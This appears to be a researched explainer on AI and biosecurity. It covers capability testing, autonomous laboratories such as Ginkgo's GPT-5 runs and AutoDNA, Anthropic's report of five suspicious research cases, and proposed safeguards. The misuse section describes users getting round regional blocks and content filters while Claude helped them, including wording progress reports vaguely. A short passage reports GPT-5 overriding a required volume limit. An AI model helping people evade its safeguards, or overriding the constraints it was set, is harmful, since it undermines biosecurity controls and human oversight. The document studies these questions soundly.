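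Many of the other tests were described too vaguely for outsiders to assess. For example, Anthropic set the threshold in one planning trial at five times the internet group's performance and gave that group's baseline as 25%. This puts the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Companies have good reason to keep dangerous details secret, but the range of a score is not a dangerous detail. Ho and Berg add that companies have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find. Four of the eight companies had published no sign of any biological testing.

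The tests also omitted physical skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics regard as the main obstacles. The Active Site trial has since examined physical skill in beginners, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies. Its results supported the criticism, because models that outscored experts on benchmarks did not significantly increase the number of beginners who finished the work. Anthropic still relied on benchmarks, planning exercises and experts' ratings to judge Mythos 5.1 in its September card.

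Companies reply that they do not need proof to take precautions. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High capability when it launched ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help with biological misuse. Anthropic had earlier applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic argues that a biological attack could be unusually severe, since a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper equipment and materials have already lowered other barriers.

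Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg consider Anthropic's decision largely justified. The tests showed that the risk was plausible, and there was no evidence that could rule it out. Safeguards also take months to develop, as METR points out, so a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would not have them ready.

Precaution also has a downside, because filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. A company that controls access to its model can loosen or tighten the filters as new evidence arrives. METR's proposal of a trial every six months depends on this ability. It does not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them if a later trial shows that they help more than expected.

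## Do autonomous laboratories remove the need for skill?

The beginners in the Active Site trial did the laboratory work by hand, and almost all of them failed to finish it. An autonomous laboratory would do much of that work for them. People who expect beginners to succeed in such a laboratory often treat three separate claims as one: that machines can replace hand skill, that AI agents can replace expert judgment, and that a novice can therefore get the same result as an expert. There is strong evidence that machines can replace a lot of hand skill, but it doesn't follow that a novice could do an expert's work.

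Suppose an experiment has ten tasks and a machine does eight of them perfectly. If a beginner has a 50% chance of getting each of the other two right, the experiment works 25% of the time. If a technician has a 95% chance on each, it works about 90% of the time. How much an autonomous laboratory would help a novice therefore depends on which tasks it leaves to people and how skilled those people are.

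Machines most clearly replace hand skill in routine liquid handling. *Autonomous Labs Create New Instrument Niches to Fill* (2026), a post by a computational biologist on the blog Omics! Omics!, calls filling a 384-well plate by hand "absolutely nerve-wracking" because it is easy to miss a column or fill one twice. The author has also run a biochemistry experiment on an autonomous laboratory called Nebula, and expects this to surprise long-time readers. The machines seem to have removed an obstacle for the author, who also gives tours of Nebula, so colleagues who know the machines were presumably close by.

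### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5, released the previous August, had directed experiments in a Boston cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. The protein is harmless and glows green, so its brightness shows how much a mixture has produced.

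GPT-5 chose a batch of recipes for cell-free protein synthesis. Machines mixed the ingredients, kept them warm and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that six rounds tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost by 40%. The full paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports a fall from $698 to $422 per gram, but it counts 29,527 recipes in the six rounds and 36,000 in the whole project. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory had set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

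GPT-5 showed some expert judgment. It designed the first round without seeing any earlier results. It later proposed, in its notebook entries, more than 20 ingredients that the laboratory did not stock. Several were important to the recipe that held the record, and GPT-5 suggested them before the team showed it the paper on that recipe.

People did much of the remaining work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machines' protocols, and GPT-5 specified only what went into each well, within limits on plate layout, controls and volumes that a validation program enforced. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail validation.

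Smith and colleagues report that two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required volume to make room for extra ingredients, which made the total volume too large. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well. This error rate is low, but it covers only designs that had passed validation, so it does not measure how often GPT-5 proposed something impossible. That frequency would matter to a user without a validation program.

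Staff also prepared the cell extract, ordered the DNA from a contractor, made up the stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first results, GPT-5 detected that readings from identical mixtures on the same plate varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, found that some were forming solids or dispensing badly, and changed them. The typical variation fell to 17%. Experienced people found and fixed the physical cause of the problem GPT-5 had detected, much as they did with the foam in Claude's work at Genentech.

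GPT-5's own contribution is hard to work out. Before the fourth round, staff improved the DNA template and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper on the record recipe. Results then improved sharply, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each change.

The cell extract and the DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The team itself set lower levels of both, so part of the saving came from a human choice. GPT-5 still found mixtures that produced more protein from less of these expensive ingredients. But Smith and colleagues did not test a conventional search program with the same number of plates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's judgment rather than from trying tens of thousands of recipes.

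The $422 figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, after the machines had picked out the promising recipes. In the plates the machines used, the same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture.

The team tried another of the best recipes on twelve other proteins and detected nine, but only six in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. OpenAI says the results cover one protein and one system, and that laboratory work involves practical details "that need experienced operators". Ginkgo's founders also stress in WNYC's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that people still have to ask the right questions.

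GPT-5 is now several generations old. Current models would probably design better experiments, but somebody would still have to make the extract and load the plates.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in a *Nature* paper published on 4 November 2026, leaves more of the work to agents. 江 (2026) explains in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, an article for China Science Daily, that in most earlier autonomous laboratories, experts set up the instruments and fixed the procedure in advance, and AI helped with separate stages. An AutoDNA user types a request in ordinary language, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents. These search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write the code, run the hardware and revise the plan based on the results.

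AutoDNA's software reads the instruments' manuals and reduces each machine to a few basic services, which it describes in plain language for the agents. A pipetting robot has two, "transfer" and "mix". The approach resembles an MHS driver with its tags. If an instrument is busy, the system can look for another with the same function and adjust the code.

Before a real run, AutoDNA tests the code in a simulation that tracks the volume of each liquid and the position of each container. The simulation once caught code that would have measured a sample before its container was in the instrument. Ginkgo's staff wrote this kind of code themselves, so AutoDNA has taken over a task that recently needed a specialist.

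新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, describes four demonstrations, all harmless:

- AutoDNA ran a commercial test for a virus's genetic material.
- It improved a way of making DNA with enzymes and reached an average yield of 97.8% per step, about as good as experts had published.
- It found a cancer-related mutation in a clinical sample.
- It stored a digital message in 78 strands of DNA and read the message back without error.

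The storage run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, nearly one a minute for eight and a half days. People mainly cleared waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them. If a single failed operation would have ruined the run, AutoDNA would have needed a failure rate of at most about one in 16,000 for an even chance of finishing. The run is impressive evidence that machines can replace hand skill.

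People did more of the work across the project as a whole. Turner notes that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. He thinks such laboratories can reduce the practical expertise and tacit knowledge a user needs, which could make useful research more accessible and risky work easier. But he points out that the paper does not establish that novices could do dangerous biological work, and does not measure how much the system would help them. The demonstrations tested the system, and testing its users would require having people with different levels of skill make the same requests.

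| Part of the work | OpenAI and Ginkgo | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | GPT-5, from ingredients that people stocked | Agents, starting from a user's request |
| Writing the machines' instructions | Ginkgo's staff | Agents, with a simulated run first |
| Handling liquids during the run | Machines | Machines |
| Preparing and loading materials | People | People |
| Dealing with physical faults | People | People, for a few equipment failures |
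| Interpreting results | GPT-5, with people checking | Agents, with people interpreting some results |

### Can agents replace expert judgment?

Both projects had a clear measure of success. In one, a brighter plate contained more protein, and in the other, success meant that a message read back from DNA matched the original. Judgment matters more when the result can be wrong even though every step was completed.

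A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, is the best-known example. Its researchers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days with no human help. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, recounts that outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. *Nature* later corrected the paper. The robots may have handled the powders well, but the dispute was about what they had made, and it took independent experts to raise it. A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so the results that somebody has to check also accumulate about 100 times as fast.

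Biology experiments can fail in more ways without any visible sign. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists unnoticed failures, drifting conditions, contamination, mixed-up samples and protocols whose intention is unclear. If two samples are swapped, each machine will report success and the measurements may look normal. An expert might notice that a result contradicts something they know about the material. A novice would have to rely on the agent to catch the problem, and current models often accept an explanation without testing it, as *TwinLab-Bench* found.

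The evidence that agents can replace judgment is therefore mixed. Agents can plan a long experiment, write the code and improve a recipe when the feedback is good, but they are less reliable at telling whether a result means what it appears to mean.

### Where the skill goes

The person who requests an experiment from an autonomous laboratory may need very little skill, but the facility still needs engineers, technicians and scientists. Similarly, a patient can get an accurate blood test without knowing how to do one, because the laboratory's staff know how.

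An autonomous laboratory can widen access even if running it takes as much skill as before. If ten specialists run a laboratory that 200 people use, those 200 people don't each have to learn the techniques or find a collaborator.

The biosecurity risk depends largely on whether the user owns the laboratory. A customer can rely on the provider's staff instead of learning their skills, but those staff may ask what an experiment is for. An owner avoids such questions but has to find the skills to run the laboratory. An argument that assumes an unskilled user can work privately relies on a kind of laboratory that none of the published projects has demonstrated.

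However, the presence of staff does not guarantee that anyone understands the experiment. A technician who refills a bottle in response to a system alert may not know what the liquid is for. At Ginkgo, the people who loaded the machines belonged to a team that knew the project's purpose. But a busy facility with hundreds of users could come to depend on people who know the machines well but very little about the experiments.

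### How many cloud laboratories are there?

Early in 2026, the author Rob Reid said on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud laboratories, and suggested they were becoming a major source of biological risk. His critics count only a handful that sell access to outside scientists, mainly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. Strateos has been shifting from hosting experiments to installing its software at clients' sites.

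The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cloud laboratory. RAND counted 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide in 2025, but most appear to be private companies' internal platforms, which outside scientists and start-ups could not use. Some firms that call themselves cloud laboratories are closer to specialised testing services.

The critics also say existing services are much harder to use than the name suggests. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff have to work with the customer to adapt a protocol to the equipment. The effort is seldom worthwhile unless the customer wants to run the same procedure many times. Tessa Alexanian, who wrote a guide to cloud laboratories for policymakers, says getting started is more like having to "establish a client relationship" than opening an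 account and placing an order.

The critics have the stronger argument for early 2026. But the number of providers is a poor measure of the risk, because one provider that accepted every customer without checks would be more accessible than fifty that screen theirs. Some obstacles may also last longer than others. Models already write code for liquid handlers better than most biologists do, so unfamiliar software will probably deter fewer people in future. Better models don't change the price of a contract or a provider's right to refuse a customer.

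### More people, or more from each expert?

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) distinguish two ways AI could increase biological risk. It can "raise the floor" by making knowledge and tools accessible to novices, or "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do what they previously could not. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, traces this distinction to 2023, when chatbots seemed to affect the floor and specialised biological models the ceiling. The paper argues that agents blur the distinction, because the same agent can operate a difficult tool for a beginner and help an expert test many more designs.

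Autonomous laboratories could also help both novices and experts, but nearly all the published results show gains in speed and scale for people who already had the skills. Ginkgo's scientists already knew how to make proteins, and GPT-5 and the machines let them test about 29,500 recipes in six months. OpenAI estimates that an autonomous laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time people working by hand would run dozens. At AutoDNA, better scheduling cut the time for a set of simultaneous experiments to about a third.

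The wet-lab bottleneck is mostly a claim about the minimum skill needed, so these results don't refute it. A laboratory that made experts ten times more productive but remained useless to beginners would leave the bottleneck in place, though it could still increase the danger from a skilled group. Conversely, a simple service that did only routine procedures might bring in many new users without helping any expert.

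More users would also mean more accidents, even if none of them wanted to do harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of people who attempt advanced biological work and what they can do. It raises concerns about hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials without established safety procedures. Someone who has only typed a request may not know the hazards of a technique, which people usually learn when they are trained in it slowly under supervision.

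### The remaining constraints

Equipment is the most obvious constraint. AutoDNA coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument, and Ginkgo's laboratory is a set of carts, each with its own machine and robot arm, joined by a track. In a *Nature* commentary reported by Sina, James Zou of Stanford University warns that without a standard interface, every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project. MHS attempts to provide one, and the partners' experience suggests it can save weeks of integration work. It connects machines a laboratory already has, so it reduces the cost of software more than the cost of equipment.

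Materials are a separate problem, because an agent can suggest ones that a laboratory cannot get. GPT-5 suggested various enzymes for the protein experiments, but the team left out most of them because it could not buy them. Materials also have to arrive in good condition and in a form that the machines can handle. Ordinary ingredients caused Ginkgo's trouble with its stock solutions, even in a well-equipped laboratory.

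Maintenance gets little attention in announcements, although a laboratory's ability to run for months depends on it. At A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the work, and the robots can't always restart it. Sisson describes a graduate student getting an alert at night, logging in from bed and trying to fix the problem through the laboratory's cameras. Ceder's team at A-Lab once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. Such problems arise, according to Omics! Omics!, because manufacturers designed most instruments for a scientist who walks up and uses them, or for processing samples in batches. Many instruments therefore still need skilled manual servicing. This could change as companies build instruments for autonomous laboratories, but as of November 2026 Omics! Omics! described that as an opportunity for inventors.

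Institutional access limits who can benefit from autonomous laboratories. The people behind these projects worked for universities, a national laboratory and large companies, which provided the buildings, budgets and staff. An outsider would need an institution to employ them or accept them as a customer. This barrier depends more on people's decisions than on technology, so it could outlast the technical obstacles, or it could disappear quickly if providers competed by asking customers fewer questions.

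These laboratories also have not shown that an agent can keep living material healthy through a long project, though machines can handle such material in some settings. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved DNA and other nucleic acids, not cells or animals. The OpenAI and Ginkgo reactions used no living cells, and A-Lab works with inorganic powders. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical argument rests mainly on the work of keeping living material healthy over long periods.

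## How did the release figure in the biosecurity debate of autumn 2026?

The release hardly figured in that debate. Public concern about AI and biological weapons grew quickly from the first days of September 2026, about a week after the preview, but no prominent article or statement seems to have connected MHS with biological misuse, so Anthropic had no public accusation to answer. A forum post or podcast remark may have made the connection without attracting much notice.

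### Comments on MHS itself

The first articles about MHS were mainly about integration, physical mistakes and computer security. On 28 August, *Anthropic’s model allows AI agents to control devices* (Moyo, 2026) reported that agents could run several instruments in parallel, for work ranging from routine drug discovery experiments to calibrating lasers on quantum computers. The same day, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Gives AI Agents Control of Machines* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised questions about permissions and monitoring. On 1 September, TechRadar's *Anthropic wants AI agents to control lab machines and robots* presented MHS as a single system for the physical world.

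Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) also discusses safety mainly in terms of running equipment properly. Anthropic covers biosecurity in a separate roadmap.

Several things probably kept biosecurity specialists from discussing MHS. Only selected laboratories and manufacturers could use it, and the specification was private, so outsiders had little to examine. The partners had worked with harmless materials, and within days specialists had more urgent news to discuss. Some may have considered MHS and decided that it made little difference, but nobody seems to have published that argument, so their silence is not evidence that MHS is safe.

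The worry that AI agents running laboratories could reduce the need for skill is older than MHS, and people discussed it using other systems as examples. On 31 July, four weeks before the preview, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that AI agents may increasingly coordinate biological software across a whole project, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation. It said this could make biological capabilities "more accessible, scalable, or sophisticated", including for people who want to do harm. Turner later raised a similar concern about AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory.

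### Early September: dual use and new viruses

On 3 September, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) summarised a Financial Times story on biological safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing more to test their models for biological risk and to control who could use them. An AI safety expert warned of a "'Mythos' moment" for biology, meaning a jump in ability like the one Anthropic's Mythos model brought in hacking. An immunologist said that "all it will take is one screw-up".

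The companies' difficulty is that the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, said that information used to create a biological weapon is also used to create a vaccine or an antidote. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, which reports her remark, adds that biological risk is harder to test than hacking, which researchers can test entirely on computers. The Active Site trial, for example, took eight weeks and cost $1.9 million.

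On 4 September, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an opinion article, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), prompted by research in which scientists had used AI to produce new viruses. Guerra argued for building several layers of defence before AI's ability to help make biological weapons became undeniable. The research showed progress in biological design, but it did not show whether an untrained person could do the laboratory work.

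### Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five cases of biological research that, in the company's view, could have supported weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence from its own platform before.

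The users were working scientists, some with ties to state or military institutions, who reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and wrote that it does not claim the scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts it found, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, in the first case, shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The users in that case regained access within days, and Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the report.

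According to Anthropic, its automatic filters stopped only part of the research, though several headlines said the company had blocked it.

| Users | What the filters did |
|---|---|
| Life scientists sharing one platform, some with links to military institutes | Blocked the first requests, though Claude later helped edit related documents |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
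| An applicant for funding at a state-associated laboratory | Did not block the work |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Let the work proceed largely unimpeded |
| A researcher in a national public programme | Let the work proceed largely unimpeded |

The amount of help varied too. In the second case, Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical. In the third, Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. All of this was work on a computer, and Anthropic describes no case in which Claude operated laboratory equipment. None of the five cases involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

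Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states are doing significant work with both peaceful and military uses, and that they routinely evade its access controls. It says the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity from what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many of the rest it found concerning, so readers cannot tell how unusual the five cases were.

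### What outsiders disputed

The dispute was mainly about what the scientists intended. Two former officials who had read the report before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens.

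Weber's statement goes further than Anthropic's. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein still found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work. Weber may have had reasons he didn't give the newspaper, but the published report doesn't establish that any of the users was developing a weapon.

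Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the pathogens involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes also study disease for defensive reasons, as the US military does to protect its troops. To judge a project, he would want to know what the researcher had published, who had funded the work, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme.

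The users' efforts to hide their locations are also ambiguous. Koblentz said the users might have wanted secrecy, which is one possible sign of a weapons programme, or might just have been scientists trying to reach the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around a regional block. If Anthropic refuses service to a whole country, every scientist there who wants to use Claude has to evade the block, so evasion does little to show whether they study vaccines or weapons.

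In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain substances vague in progress reports. A regional block does not explain this instruction. But the researcher might have had other reasons for it, such as a funder's confidentiality rules, so it does not settle the question.

Even asking the scientists might not reveal the purpose of their research. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A defector who had helped run the programme described colleagues who learned its real purpose only after they were promoted.

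The timing of the report could raise doubts about Anthropic's motives. According to WDBO, the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and one of its researchers had announced two days earlier that he was resigning over the industry's conduct. But Anthropic had investigated several of the cases and banned accounts in May, so the resignation cannot have prompted those investigations, though it may have affected how much attention they received.

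### Trained scientists and the skill barrier

The wet-lab bottleneck argument mainly concerns people without laboratory training. The scientists in Anthropic's cases were already trained and worked in research institutions. In the second case, Anthropic inferred from the data that the research group probably had the material it was studying. If any of these users intended harm, a barrier against novices would not have stopped them.

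Suppose that 100 untrained people and two trained scientists want to misuse biology. If each untrained person has a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work and each scientist has a 50% chance, the expected number of successes is one in each group, so a safeguard that stopped every untrained person would remove only half the risk.

Anthropic designed its filters to keep novices from information that would make known weapons accessible to them, which is why the filters let the last two cases through. The company says it focused on novices because its older models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer be sure of this with current models. It has also concluded that filters alone cannot separate helpful from harmful research at this level, because both involve the same technical questions.

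However, none of the cases involved a beginner, so they don't show whether a beginner with AI could do the work, and they don't refute the claim that laboratory skill is a bottleneck. They also don't show that beginners aren't trying, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and a beginner whose first question was refused would probably not qualify.

Trained scientists can also face a skill barrier. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, even leading virologists in the Soviet programme needed years of further training. The cases in Anthropic's report concern research plans, funding applications, data and computer models, all of which come well before a working weapon. General laboratory skill might not be enough for the later stages, and the report provides no evidence of how much AI would help with them.

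It therefore makes sense to consider the two groups separately. An analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead.

The MHS pilots also involved specialists, so they and the threat report both leave open what a novice could do.

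### Disagreement after the report

On 11 September, Axios discussed the five cases together with the AI-designed viruses and the lack of US rules for testing AI models. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. It found that 70% believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states.

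So the experts were most worried about a different group from the one Anthropic had described the day before. Their concern is reasonable, but a survey measures opinion, and experts have overestimated beginners before. In the Active Site trial, about a fifth as many people finished the central tasks with AI as forecasters had expected, though newer models may have narrowed that gap.

Some experts told Axios that they would prefer AI systems built for one research purpose to agents that plan and act independently. One such system is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Their objection to autonomous agents is close to the subject of MHS, but it applies equally to agents that never operate a machine.

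Quite a few other scientists were less worried and thought current measures were sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, disagreed that US measures were sufficient. He credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the cases, but called it a serious problem that its efforts were voluntary and that no government policy required companies to assess their models for such risks.

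### Anthropic's own biology laboratory

Anthropic was expanding its own work in biology while it was warning about biological misuse. Its plans for wet laboratories were public well before September. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* reported on a talk at a conference in San Jose in early May. The company hoped to speed up drug discovery by combining its general AI models with laboratory results. According to the article, a tenfold acceleration would depend on solving problems with training data, and on whether models could use experimental results to go beyond what people already know.

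Anthropic has since reported that the laboratory determined the first three-dimensional structure of a vault, a large hollow particle, from prokaryotes, the group of organisms that includes bacteria. Claude helped at each step. The result shows that Anthropic now has people who can test Claude's scientific advice in laboratory experiments, which would help in studying its benefits and risks.

Some of the scepticism about Anthropic's biology work was commercial. After a company event on 30 June, R&D World asked whether Anthropic had become a drug developer and answered "Not really." It thought the company was trying to resemble the customers it wanted to sell to, and noted that Anthropic had not said what it would do with promising drug candidates. This criticism came before the MHS preview and had nothing to do with biosecurity.

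The laboratory does give Anthropic a stronger interest in the outcome of the biosecurity debate. Strict filters can frustrate the scientists it wants as customers, while a serious case of misuse could lead governments to restrict the whole business. These incentives conflict, so they are a poor basis for guessing whether Anthropic exaggerates the danger or plays it down.

### What would show that the barrier is falling?

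The debate reached governments in the following weeks. Around the start of October, Anthropic's chief executive urged the UN Security Council to support a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. On 6 October, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary agreement that covers biosecurity among other risks.

Three days later, in the Fortune article *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) asked what evidence would show that AI had weakened the physical barriers to misuse. Panjabi wrote that a model can write a research protocol, but carrying it out takes a capable person with DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers".

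Panjabi's argument is sound for someone who starts with only an AI model. It is less reassuring about the case he uses to introduce it, the second of Anthropic's five, because that researcher worked in a credible institution and probably already had access to a laboratory and materials. The barriers Panjabi lists did not stand between the researcher and the experiments.

He proposes watching for three developments:

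- somebody without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment;
- somebody orders a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence from a supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory;
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires.

The first and third directly test the wet-lab bottleneck. Anthropic's cases meet neither, because the users were experts, and AutoDNA's demonstrations don't either, because they did not test novices.

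Panjabi takes the idea of agreed warning signs from his work on disease outbreaks, where his team had decided beforehand to act if there was sustained spread between people. The word "substantially" is much less exact. If a larger trial confirmed the gain of 13.5 percentage points in growing cells that the Active Site trial suggested, officials could still disagree about whether it was substantial. They would also have to decide how much they can infer about dangerous work from a harmless task, since nobody can responsibly run the trial on the dangerous work itself.

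## What safeguards against biological misuse have been proposed?

James Zou recommends that laboratories screen proposed experiments before carrying them out, because a laboratory's machines can perform an experiment perfectly even if nobody should be running it. "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity," he writes, in a passage Turner quotes from his *Nature* commentary on AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory where AI agents plan and run experiments.

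AutoDNA already simulates each run, but only to check whether the code will work, so it would pass a harmful experiment that contained no errors. Turner therefore wants a separate assessment of the proposed work, along with access controls, records of who authorised the work and tests of the whole system. Other proposals would add safeguards outside the laboratory, either in the AI model or at the company that supplies the DNA.

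| Safeguard | What it is meant to establish | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Review before an experiment | Whether anyone should run it | The laboratory |
| User verification | Who is asking, and whether they have a legitimate reason | The laboratory or cloud provider |
| Authorisation records | Who approved the work | The laboratory |
| Model refusals and monitoring | Whether the AI model should help | The AI company |
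| Tests of the complete system | Whether the other checks work | Laboratories, AI companies or outside testers |
| DNA-order screening | Whether this customer should receive this sequence | DNA suppliers and makers of DNA synthesis machines |

### The dispute over AutoDNA's oversight

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned in *Nature*'s news section whether people supervise AutoDNA closely enough. He said that once somebody has started the work, they are no longer "in the loop" and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must explicitly authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

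In replying, Chen described what the laboratory would need, and so accepted much of Lucks's point. The demonstrations were harmless, and a research team can reasonably show that a system works before writing rules for outside users. But the plan would have to be in place before the laboratory opened to those users.

Views differ on how often a person should step in. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* describes a proposal that treats fully blind automation as ethically unacceptable and would require a person to approve every transition between designing an experiment, building what it needs, testing it and learning from the results. A scientist quoted by GEN, a biotechnology magazine, instead compares laboratories with self-driving cars, in which people choose the destination but don't always need to drive.

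The choice of goal matters most for biosecurity because it determines what the experiment will make. A person who approves a plan to produce a harmless protein does not need to approve each change of temperature. One AutoDNA run involved more than 11,000 hardware operations, too many for anyone to meaningfully approve one by one. But the agent should need new approval to produce a different protein.

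### Review before an experiment runs

In a pre-experiment review, the laboratory decides whether to accept a proposed experiment. *Safe(r) self-driving labs* suggests rating hazards from 0 (harmless) to 3 (high risk) and having a person review any rating in which the software has low confidence. For example, a request to measure the protein in a food sample might get a confident 0 and start at once, while a request that the software could not classify would wait for a person to review it.

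The main burden is the reviewers' time. Suppose a cloud laboratory receives 10,000 proposals a year, flags 5% of them and spends two hours reviewing each flagged proposal. The review takes 1,000 hours, about half of one specialist's working year. If the software is so cautious that it flags half the proposals, the laboratory needs five specialists, and many customers have to wait for an answer.

Researchers already face some duties of this kind under a policy on high-risk life sciences research that the US government issued in July 2026. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health said the policy rests on three principles: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions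 and funders are accountable for doing so. An autonomous laboratory at a university could build on the university's existing review, but a committee that considers a project only once, before it starts, would not see the new experiments an agent designs each night.

Reviewers also judge a proposal without seeing the motive behind it. Experts who studied Anthropic's five cases knew more about the scientists than a laboratory usually knows about a new customer, but still could not agree on whether the scientists were doing anything wrong. Review is therefore better at stopping work that nobody should do than at judging work that is acceptable only for some people.

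### Verified users and records

User verification addresses part of that problem. A provider checks who a customer is, where they work and whether the request fits their stated purpose. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* points out that a new customer already has to establish a client relationship with the provider. For now, cloud laboratories could therefore add these checks easily. If getting started becomes as easy as opening an online account, providers will have to add them deliberately.

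Verification is hardest on legitimate users without a well-known employer, such as students, independent researchers and new companies. Requiring stricter checks only when the risk is higher could reduce this burden. Stuff reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed this for biological AI tools, with access to each tool depending on its risk. A laboratory could similarly let anyone with a confirmed identity run a routine protein test, and ask for an institution's approval before riskier work.

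Some of these measures would be useful even if nobody attempted misuse. GovAI notes that tracking dangerous materials and controlling access to them also prevents accidents, because only trained people then handle them.

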